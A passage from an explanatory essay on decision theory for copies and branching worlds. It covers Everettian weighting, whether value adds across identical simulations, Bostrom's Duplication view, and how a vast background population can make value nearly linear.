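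The weighted sum doesn't capture this. Suppose that having two legs is worth 10, one leg 6, and none 0. If the legless twin's branch has a weight of 1%, the operation is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 by the weighted sum, which is more than 6, so Price should consent. Price replies that before an ordinary operation, he can mostly disregard the version of himself who ends up with no legs because he is confident that this person will never exist, but in the branching case that person exists and suffers, however small the weight.

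Price also doubts that one should add up the successors' welfare. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes six children better off and nobody worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair. Price suggests that people might likewise want to guarantee all their successors a minimum, while tolerating unequal good luck. Someone might buy lottery tickets in a branching world because nearly all her successors lose only a little and one is certain to win the jackpot.

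According to Price, the philosopher Hilary Greaves replied that dividing things among one's successors differs from dividing them among strangers or children, because all the successors are "me". Price answers that decision theory concerns what the chooser cares about now, which may include people who aren't her future selves. He imagines choosing between plans for a group of children and learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He could then consider each child only as someone he might become, weighted by the probability of becoming that child. But he could also keep caring about all the children as before, and he says this wouldn't be irrational.

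### What the utility function can absorb

In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) answers that Price can get most of what he wants by changing his utilities. If he dreads leaving any successor legless, he can lower the value of having no legs from 0 to −1,000. The operation is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, and he should refuse. Wallace isn't inclined to change his own utilities this way, even if that makes him seem callous.

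If Price would refuse any amount of suffering, however small the weight of the branch, he violates the continuity axiom. Wallace thinks no physical agent could have such preferences, because acting on them would require arbitrarily fine distinctions. He adds that his proof needs continuity mainly to rule out infinite utilities, and that one could extend the result to allow them.

This is a good answer to someone who fears terrible outcomes, but it doesn't help with fairness. In the example of the wills, giving six children $1,100 and one $1,000 produces more total utility than giving all seven $1,000, for any utility function that increases with money. The equal will can be better only if a child's utility depends on what the other children receive, and then value is no longer separable. Likewise, in the vaccine case, changing the values of getting A and getting B can't make C the best button.

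Wallace discusses a case closer to the vaccines and credits it to the philosopher Adam Elga. A student prefers physics to history, but likes the idea of one successor studying each. Wallace asks what would stop the successor who got history from switching to physics, since switching wouldn't hurt the other successor. If she would switch, the student's plan conflicts with what her successor wants, which violates a condition Wallace calls diachronic consistency. If she wouldn't, studying history as a result of the split must be worth more to her than studying history without a split, and the formula can treat it as a separate reward.

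The second answer also fits the vaccines. A copy who has vaccine B and knows that the other has A doesn't want to switch, because the pair would lose its guarantee. So preferring C needn't cause conflict over time if the copies still share an aim. One can keep the weighted sum by counting "B while the other copy has A" as its own reward, but that reward describes what happens to both copies, so one still can't score each copy separately.

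Wallace's case for diachronic consistency is also weaker for a copying machine than for quantum branching. He thinks it would be callous but not irrational to make one copy of yourself, send it to do a dangerous job and stop it from shirking. In an Everettian world, people branch trillions of times a second, and nobody could plan anything if their aims clashed with those of their successors. A single duplication doesn't threaten the ability to plan, so N and S can't use this argument to show that their original must value them separately.

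Others question the argument even for quantum branching. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) concludes that the proof is mostly correct after some repairs, but that it isn't clear that rationality requires its axioms. Kent (2009) argues in *One world versus many* that coherent, rational strategies can violate some of these axioms.

### Are the weights beliefs or degrees of concern?

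Even if the values add up, one still has to choose the weights. These might only describe how much the chooser cares about each copy, though it is natural to think of them as probabilities of turning out to be each one.

*Against Self-Location* illustrates this with five copies who bet on their assigned numbers, a case the philosopher Emily Adlam adapted from an example by David Albert. The copies are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They then spend a year in a coma, fed in proportion to their numbers, so they end up with very different masses. They can't tell their masses apart when they wake, so they all bet the same way.

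| What every copy bets | Copies that win | Winners' share of total mass |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | 2 of 5 | 11% |
| "2" | 1 of 5 | 11% |
| "4" | 1 of 5 | 22% |
| "10" | 1 of 5 | 56% |

The copies should therefore bet "1" if they want the greatest total winnings, and "10" if they care about each other in proportion to mass. They agree about every physical fact either way. In an ordinary bet, wanting to win as much as possible doesn't tell you how often a coin lands heads, so you still have to examine or toss it. Here, the weights follow from deciding how much each copy's winnings matter. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, the weights express the chooser's goals, and that rationality doesn't require any particular set of weights.

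Wallace objects to Albert's original version, in which the successors are in quantum branches. He argues that someone who cares more about heavier successors would want the lucky ones to gain weight and the unlucky ones to lose it, and might have to hire minders to make sure they do. This is a fair objection to weighting by mass as a general rule, but it is weaker in Adlam's case, because the copies have already gained their weight by the time they bet.

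In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Sebens and Carroll defend the view that the weights are beliefs. After a measurement, but before she looks at the result, an observer doesn't know which branch she is in. They argue that her probabilities for what one detector shows shouldn't depend on that detector's surroundings. Suppose the measurement produces two branches that the theory treats alike. In the first branch, one detector shows a heart and another shows a club, and in the second, they show a diamond and a spade.

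Rewiring the second detector to swap the club and the spade shouldn't change the probability of a heart, so the first branch is as probable as before. If we consider only the second detector, the probability of a spade shouldn't change either. But the spade has moved from the second branch to the first, so the two branches must be equally probable. When the branches have unequal weights, a longer version of the argument gives the Born rule. For ordinary copies, a stronger version of their principle makes each copy equally probable.

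This supports even odds for N and S in the dark rooms, if one accepts the principle. It is less helpful to the original before she is copied. Sebens and Carroll say that someone who knows the whole physical situation has nothing to be uncertain about before a measurement, though they think she can still have rules for choosing. Unless there were two people all along, as Noonan believes, the original's weights can't be her probabilities of becoming N or S, so they have to express how much she cares about each.

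If the original weighted her copies by how much food they start with, S would count ten times as much as N. The original would then approve of taking N's only unit to give S 3 units whenever L is below 29, instead of below 2. At L = 1,000, she would approve only if she gave N almost no weight. She couldn't defend that weighting by saying that she would probably be S, because one copy is certain to be N, so she would have to say that N hardly matters to her.

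Even if we settled the weights, we still wouldn't know whether the values can be added together. You and your clone can agree that each of you has an even chance of being the original, and you should still press C.

### A test for survival cases

We can use the vaccine buttons to test whether it is suitable to treat copies like the outcomes of a lottery. Suppose the original faces a choice like the one in Harsanyi's comparison of two coins. One option is a coin toss that leaves both copies alive or both dead, and the other is a procedure that is certain to save exactly one. If she gives the copies equal weight and their food is the same in both cases, the weighted sum makes the two options equally good.

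Someone passes the test if she is indifferent between the coin toss and saving exactly one copy, whichever copy that is. N's survival then matters as much to her whether or not S survives, and she can treat the copies' lives like the outcomes of a lottery. If she prefers to save exactly one, a copy's death matters less to her when the other lives, and the formula fails. It also fails if she prefers the coin toss, perhaps because she thinks a lone survivor would be miserable.

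Failing the test can change whether the original should accept a bet. Suppose the first survivor is worth 1,000 to her and a second adds only 100. S is safe and would get 500 units in exchange for N's only unit of food. Under a formula that sets L at 1,000 for each copy, N's death is a loss of 1,001, including the unit of food, so the original should refuse the exchange. But with S alive, she loses only 101 if N dies, so she should accept.

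Someone who wants only that at least one copy survives gains nothing from N's survival as long as S is safe. She would then want N to accept the running bet, because it raises N's average holding. If S were also in danger, N might be the only survivor, so she would want N to refuse.

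## Whether value grows in proportion to the number of survivors

Someone who values a second surviving copy at a tenth of the first has a utility function that is curved in the number of survivors rather than in money. The earlier sections added up u over everyone for N and S, which assumes that each life is worth the same however many others survive. To test this assumption, suppose that all survivors do equally well, so that value depends only on how many there are. Let V(n) be the value of n survivors, with V(0) = 0.

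### What each person would choose

In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines 1,000 people drowning. You can either save one randomly chosen person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving everyone. Each person has a 0.1% chance of living if you choose the first option and a 1% chance if you choose the second, so all 1,000 want you to gamble, even though you will probably save nobody. Carlsmith suspects that anyone who refuses cares more about having saved someone than about helping.

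The same reasoning leads to exact proportionality. Saving k people at random gives each a chance of k in 1,000, and so does a k-in-1,000 chance of saving everyone. If only each person's chance matters, the two are equally good:

V(k) = (k ÷ 1,000) × V(1,000)

Saving ten people for certain is therefore worth the same as the gamble, and saving one is worth a tenth as much. This is Harsanyi's Pareto principle applied to a group of people.

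Carlsmith also reaches this result without asking what anyone wants. Suppose you save all 1,000 people, including Bob, if you draw ball 1 from an urn of 100 balls. Saving Bob if you draw ball 2 instead seems no better or worse, since the two balls are equally likely. You can reassign others to different balls in the same way until each ball saves ten people. If none of these changes makes the gamble better or worse, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving ten for certain.

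Each move assumes that rescuing Bob is worth as much when he is the only survivor as when 999 others survive with him. Someone who values survivors by the square root of their number would disagree. For them, the gamble is worth 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, before the moves and √10, or about 3.16, after them. Carlsmith acknowledges that lives are an easy case because the value of each one is plausibly independent of the others, and the urn argument can't persuade someone who rejects this independence.

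His third argument starts from gambles that many people would accept. If you are always indifferent between saving some number of people and a coin toss that saves either twice as many or nobody, then applying this seven times makes saving one person as good as a 1-in-128 chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 has both a higher probability and a larger prize, so you should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

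Refusing the whole sequence while accepting each toss as it comes can also cost you money. Before the first toss, you would pay a dollar to cancel the second, and if the first landed heads, you would pay another to reinstate it. But a person with square-root values wouldn't accept the tosses, since a coin toss would have to save four times as many people as the certain option to be worth taking. They would need a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives to give up one certain rescue.

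Some philosophers think it matters whether you know who will be saved. If you know that the certain option would save Alice, she no longer wants you to gamble, because the gamble cuts her chance of survival from 100% to 1%. Carlsmith replies that everyone should then pay to stop you from finding out whom you would save, which seems absurd. Even if you know, the gamble still saves nine more people on average, because Alice's chance falls by 99 percentage points while each of the other 999 people gains one point.

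A reader of the essay raised a more practical doubt. In an emergency, you may have good evidence that you can save one person but only a guess that you have a 1% chance of saving 1,000. That is a good reason to distrust the 1% estimate, but it doesn't affect how much 1,000 lives are worth once you know the estimate is right.

### One hundred identical simulations

*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, by Wei Dai, describes a case where people often have the opposite preference. Everyone on Earth lives in a computer simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in different places. The copies can't communicate, but they stay identical because they run the same deterministic program. The organisation that pays for the servers is almost out of money. It can keep one copy running and shut down the other 99, or stake its remaining money on a bet with a 1% chance of keeping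 all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The organisation is indifferent between these options, and Omega lets you choose.

Each copy has a 1% chance of surviving under either option, but Wei Dai prefers to keep one for certain and guesses that most people would agree. He attributes this to an intuition that extra identical copies add little value as long as one survives. He thinks the same intuition explains why people see little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

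At least three kinds of values would produce his preference. His values might be concave in the number of copies, such as its square root. Or he might value only that at least one copy survives, so that additional copies are worth nothing.

The third keeps value linear and changes how probabilities count. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, you value a bet by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility theory uses the probability itself, but a cautious person might use its square, so that a 1% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.0001. This violates the independence axiom, but Buchak thinks a rational person may violate it.

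| How the chooser values the results | Keep one copy | 1% chance of keeping 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in copies | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of the number of copies | 1 | 0.1 |
| Linear, with squared probabilities | 1 | 0.01 |
| Only whether some copy survives | 1 | 0.01 |

One commenter attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 does more for them than their last, and that this doesn't explain why the first simulation should matter more than the hundredth. Buchak's theory avoids this problem because it allows someone to dislike a gamble even if every simulation matters equally.

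All three explanations have a problem in the drowning case. Under each, saving one person is worth 1, while the 1% chance of saving 1,000 is worth 0.32, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. Anyone who applies them to strangers must therefore save one person, even though the gamble would make each of the 1,000 ten times more likely to live. To justify gambling for the strangers but keeping one guaranteed simulation, you need a reason that applies only to identical copies.

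Variety might be such a reason. Suppose there are nine copies of Bob and one Alice, and eight of the ten must die. Choosing at random would give Alice only a 20% chance of surviving. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay would instead let eight Bobs die, by analogy with books, since owning two copies of one book isn't as good as owning two different books. On this view, the number of different people matters as well as the number of survivors, and the 1,000 drowning people are all different.

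The preference for one simulation could also be partly practical. Some commenters noticed that the organisation could use the surviving copy to restart the others if it found more money. This gives even someone with linear values a reason to keep one, so a fair test has to rule out restarting the others.

Another commenter pointed out that guaranteeing one survivor doesn't lower your own simulation's chance, which is 1% either way. Only the first option guarantees that some copy survives, so you may as well choose it even if you doubt that this matters. This argument works as a tie-breaker when the odds are equal. If the gamble gave each copy a 2% chance, choosing the guarantee would halve each copy's chance of living, and you would have to decide how much you valued a guaranteed survivor.

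One reader disagreed with Wei Dai and thought the gamble was obviously right. The reader's reason was that every copy who chooses certainty condemns 99 others while hoping to be the one that survives, whereas copies who gamble live or die together. This reader seems to value a shared fate for its own sake, which linear value doesn't explain either.

### Fifty copies that are safe elsewhere

A commenter on the same essay imagined that somebody else is running another 50 copies of the simulation, which are certain to continue. The commenter asked whether this makes it seem more reasonable to be indifferent between keeping one of your 100 copies and gambling for all of them, and added the option of turning off all 100 servers and spending the money on having a good time.

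The table gives the value that each option adds to the 50 safe copies.

| How the chooser values the results | Keep one | 1% chance of keeping 100 | Turn all 100 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in copies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square root of the number of copies | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Linear, with squared probabilities | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Only whether some copy survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The commenter found indifference between the first two options "counterintuitive but not wrong", and still preferred both to turning everything off. Linear value gives exactly this pattern. Square-root value comes fairly close, since keeping one is now only about 1.4 times as good as gambling, down from ten times as good before. Someone who cares only that some copy survives has no reason to save any of the 100, and should take the money.

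Adding the safe copies doesn't change which bet you prefer if you square the probabilities, because those copies survive whatever happens. So if the 50 safe copies weaken your preference for certainty, you probably have concave values and not just a dislike of risk.

The commenter went further, arguing that a large enough universe surely contains other copies, so we should already think as if some were safe. But in the comments, Wei Dai suggests that his intuition applies only to copies relatively near each other. He says it doesn't fully extend to copies in other quantum branches, and that he has no theory of why. Without such a theory, it is hard to say which copies should count as replacements for the ones about to be lost.

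### Whether two identical brains have two experiences

A hundred identical copies may have only one experience between them. If so, shutting down 99 of them takes nothing away from anyone. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view Unification. He argues instead for Duplication, the view that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences.

Bostrom argues on ethical grounds that, under Unification, making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason against making the copy. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if a brain in the same state happened to exist somewhere else. Bostrom thinks these implications are far-fetched. He also considers it quite likely that the universe is infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere whatever we do. If Unification were also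 true, nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

Bostrom's second argument is that counting identical experiences only once would undermine our evidence from measurements. We measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1 kelvin. We can trust our reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. Under that way of counting, however, each possible experience of a reading occurs exactly once, so correct readings are no more common than mistaken ones.

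The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a case in which surgeons exchange matching pieces of two identical brains until the brains have swapped all their matter. If you start as one of the brains, you end up on the other side of the operating table without crossing it. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that the puzzle is about who is where, and that there is an experience on each side of the table throughout.

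Bostrom also considers when one experience becomes two. In his example, someone slices a computer that runs a conscious mind in half along the length of every wire, inserts a layer of insulation between the halves, and then moves them apart. He thinks the second experience begins when the insulation is inserted, because each half could then respond to different inputs. He argues that unreliable parts or partial separation can even produce a fractional number of experiences. A theory of value would then need to assign a value to one and a half copies. Linear value does this easily, but a rule that counts only distinct people has no obvious way to do it.

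Even if there are two experiences, we still have to decide how much the second is worth. When a reader mentioned Bostrom's paper, Wei Dai asked whether people prefer to keep one simulation because they half-believe in Unification, or because they think two identical streams of experience are less than twice as valuable as one. Someone who thinks value grows with the square root of the number of copies can accept everything Bostrom argues about counting experiences. But pain makes this view harder to hold. If the badness of suffering also grew with the square root, torturing a hundredth identical copy would be only 5% as bad as torturing the first, and few people would want to defend that.

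Discounting copies may also conflict with using probabilities at all. *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* begins with a God who rewinds a deterministic universe to watch somebody's worst ten minutes again. The repetition doesn't seem to harm anyone, which suggests that exact duplicates add no value. But suppose you gain a dollar in 99 of 100 parallel worlds and lose a dollar in the other. Ordinarily, your average gain would be 98 cents. If the 99 winners are identical and count only once, the gain and loss cancel out. The essay reluctantly concludes that value must be linear in copies.

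This conclusion doesn't follow for ordinary gambles. When you throw a hundred-sided die, only one result happens, so there aren't 99 winners whose value you need to add up. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of winners in many separate throws approaches 99%, but that doesn't determine how much any number of winners is worth. You can therefore weight outcomes by their probability and still value copies in proportion to the square root of their number. The two conflict only if all the worlds exist, as they do on the many-worlds interpretation. The copies and the possible results are then the same things, so you can't discount one without discounting the other.

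### Risking everyone for a larger population

What some writers call the Linear Utility Hypothesis says that the value of someone having certain experiences doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere. It implies that a hundred planets of happy people are worth a hundred times as much as one. Critics reply with larger gambles than Carlsmith's. Suppose humanity can either have 10^100 long and happy lives for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such lives and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If value is linear, the gamble is ten times as good. Almost everyone would presumably refuse it, even though neither probability is tiny.

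Neither taking the square root of the number of survivors nor squaring the probabilities can explain a firm refusal of the gamble, because each makes the two options equally good. With the square root, the certain option is worth 10^50 and the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10^51, which is also 10^50. With squared probabilities, the certain option is worth 10^100 and the gamble is worth 0.01 × 10^102, which is also 10^100. A logarithmic curve explains the refusal better because it makes the certain option worth more. If we count powers of ten and give extinction a value of 0, the certain option is worth 100 and the gamble 10.2.

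But people alive today would have another reason to refuse, because the gamble gives them a 90% chance of dying now. In the drowning case, the group of people was fixed and each of them gained from the gamble, whereas here the extra people exist only if the gamble succeeds. A refusal might therefore come from concern for the people who already exist, in which case we would learn little from it about whether value is linear.

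To separate the two, suppose that all 10^102 people already exist and are in danger. You can either save a random 1% of them for certain or take a 10% chance of saving everyone. The numbers of survivors are the same as before, but now taking the bet raises each person's chance of living from 1% to 10%. All of them want you to take it, but there is still a 90% chance that humanity ends.

Anyone who still refuses must think it matters that somebody survives, apart from how this affects each person's prospects. This view is coherent, and people who care about history, culture or future generations have reasons to hold it. But they must accept that it justifies cutting the chance of survival by nine tenths for each of the 10^102 people.

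Suppose you could either live the rest of your life normally or relive the coming year over and over, losing your memories each time. If the value of a life were the sum of the value of its years, you should choose repetition whenever the coming year is better than the average of your remaining years. Hardly anyone would choose it, which shows that people care how their experiences fit together. It doesn't follow that the value of separate people's lives combines in the same way.

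Linear value also leads to strange behaviour when probabilities are tiny. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks you for $5 and claims to be able to affect an astronomical number of lives. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger can name a number so large that someone with linear values should pay. Carlsmith points out that the same happens with any unbounded utility function, which is one reason he is interested in bounded ones. Square-root value doesn't avoid the problem, since the stranger only has to name a larger number.

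Unlimited linear value also fails to rank some gambles with infinitely many possible results. Suppose there is a ½ chance of 2 survivors, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of survivors, so the total is infinite. Adding one survivor to every outcome clearly makes the gamble better, but the total is still infinite. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility cover such gambles and permit only bounded utility functions. Under those axioms, value can be proportional to the number of survivors only if that number has a limit.

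Some critics of linear value concede that it may be a good approximation for small changes. If you would pay some amount to save 2,000 birds, it seems reasonable to pay about ten times as much to save 20,000, because both numbers are tiny compared with the total number of birds. In a large enough universe, perhaps everything we can affect is also tiny compared with the total.

### Why a vast universe might make value nearly linear

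The argument from a vast universe has four premises.

1. Value depends on the total number of happy lives, and it rises smoothly with that number. It may rise more and more slowly.
2. We live in a vast multiverse, such as the one that the many-worlds interpretation describes, so the total number of happy lives is enormous. Assume that it is finite.
3. Almost all of these lives are beyond our influence.
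4. A short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

If B lives exist whatever we do and we add n more, then

V(B + n) − V(B) ≈ n × V′(B)

where V′(B) is the slope of the curve at B. The slope is the same whichever option we choose, so we should treat each additional life in our part of the multiverse as worth the same.

For example, suppose value is the square root of the number of copies. With a million background copies, keeping one of the 100 simulations adds √1,000,001 − 1,000, or about 0.0005. A 1% chance of keeping all 100 adds 0.01 × (√1,000,100 − 1,000), which is only about 0.0025% less. With no background copies, the gamble adds a tenth as much value as keeping one simulation.

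The argument doesn't apply to money. However many people live in other galaxies, N still needs their last unit of food to survive, and S can survive without their tenth. So someone who accepts all four premises should still want N to refuse the running bet when L is above 2.

The first premise also doesn't guarantee the nearly straight curve that the argument requires across all the lives at stake. Suppose each additional copy is worth 90% as much as the one before. This curve is smooth and always rises, but its slope falls by the same proportion over any 100 copies, even after a million others. Keeping one simulation is then about ten times as good as gambling for 100, however many others exist.

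Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove several results about when the argument works. One concerns average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them. Adding n people with welfare w to a background of B people with average welfare c changes the average by

n × (w − c) ÷ (B + n)

When B is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes, so the effect is almost exactly proportional to n. An average utilitarian then makes the same choices as someone who adds up how far each person's welfare is above c.

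The practical difference can be large. Tarsney and Thomas consider how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population from existing. They assume 10^10 present people with an average welfare of 1, 10^17 future people with an average of 2, a background population with an average of 0, and an even chance of catastrophe. By their figures, an average utilitarian should accept the following sacrifices to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion.

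| Background population | Acceptable loss of average welfare for present people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10^13 | 0.000004 |
| 10^20 | 0.02 |

With the largest background, the answer is practically the same as for someone who adds up welfare. But Tarsney and Thomas find an exception in one theory, which gives the worst-off person the most weight and each better-off person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below. Even with a large background, this theory doesn't reduce to adding up welfare. When everyone is equally well off, it behaves like the curve on which each new copy is worth 90% as much as the last.

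In Buchak's theory with squared probabilities, a background makes a difference only if it is uncertain. Suppose every number of background copies up to a million is equally likely, independently of the gamble. Keeping one simulation still adds 1 to the total value, but the 1% chance of keeping 100 now adds about 0.9999, compared with 0.01 when the background is certain. A small gamble hardly changes the overall spread of possible totals, so even a very cautious person can treat it as linear.

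### How large is the background?

Tarsney and Thomas don't rely on the many-worlds interpretation. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming 10^11 alive at any time and one in ten dying each year. This is far more than the 10^10 people alive today, so anything that happens to those people is a small change by comparison. But it is far fewer than the 10^52 human-like lives that one estimate allows for a civilisation spread across the stars. For stakes that large to be a small change, the background would have to include other civilisations. They note that more than 99% of the universe is out of our reach, but that the existence of such civilisations is speculative.

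Past mammals also don't help someone who discounts only identical copies, because they don't make the hundredth copy of Earth's simulation any more or less of a repetition. For this person, B counts only other copies of the same simulation, and there may be none unless the universe is large enough for them to arise by chance.

Someone can reject the second premise by caring only about what happens in their own universe, or only about people they could affect. Defenders of the argument think caring about happy lives per universe is as odd as caring about happy lives per acre. Tarsney and Thomas show that limiting concern in this way can also create pointless conflicts between people with the same values, such as two people who choose one after the other and each want the highest average welfare among everyone living from the time of their own choice onward.

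The first person chooses between creating someone with welfare 0, who will be gone before the second choice, and someone with welfare −1, who will live after it. The second person then chooses between creating three people with welfare 5 and one with welfare 6. If the first picks 0, the second will ignore that life and create the one person with welfare 6, for an average of 3 from the first person's point of view. If the first picks −1, the second will create the three people, which raises the first person's average to 3.5. The first therefore picks −1, although both would have done better with 0 and three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the first and 5 for the second.

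Wei Dai's intuition about nearby copies faces a similar problem, since people in different places will disagree about which copies are near. Someone who cares only that some copy survives has an even harder choice about whether distant copies count. If they do, one probably survives already, and nothing that happens here matters to that person. If they don't, the person has to draw a boundary and explain why a copy just outside it is no replacement.

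### When lives, decisions or luck aren't separate

The first premise treats happy lives as interchangeable. Even some people who accept the argument think that the variety of lives matters too. They argue that lives are easier to make different from one another when they are in the same universe, so variety should make value rise faster than the number of lives there. This depends on where variety counts. If someone wants variety within each quantum branch, every new settlement makes it more likely that a new life closely resembles an existing one, so additional lives are worth less.

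A second objection is that our decisions may matter beyond the effects of our actions. If a million people elsewhere reason exactly as you do, you can infer from your choice what all of them will choose, which makes the third premise doubtful. Suppose 10,000 organisations each have 100 copies of the same simulation, with no other copies, and all of them make the choice that Wei Dai described.

| What every organisation does | Copies that survive | Square-root value |
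|---|---|---|
| Keeps one | 10,000 | 100 |
| Gambles, each with a separate draw | About 10,000 | 99.9 |
| Gambles, all on one draw | 1,000,000 with a 1% chance, otherwise none | 10 |

As with the gambling species, the gamble is dangerous when everyone shares the same risk. If one draw decides the outcome for everyone, gambling is ten times worse than keeping one, as it was for a single organisation with no background copies. Defenders of the argument doubt that very different versions of Earth would make the same choice often enough to matter.

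Quantum events turn out differently in different branches, but some uncertain facts are the same in all of them. If you bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is odd, you win in every branch or lose in every branch. When everyone who reasons as you do makes the same bet, they all win or all lose, so a large multiverse gives no protection against losing everywhere.

Such facts can also determine how many lives there are. Suppose that, depending on an unsolved question in mathematics or physics, there are either 1,000,000 or 10,000 background lives, and you think both are equally likely. With square-root value, an extra life adds about 0.0005 in the large world and 0.005 in the small one. You are offered a bet that saves three lives in the large world and costs one in the small world. On average it saves one life, but its expected change in value is

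½ × 3 × 0.0005 − ½ × 1 × 0.005 = −0.00175

so you should refuse. As in the earlier bet between turning out rich and turning out poor, value is nearly linear within each outcome but has a different slope in each, and a large background doesn't change that.
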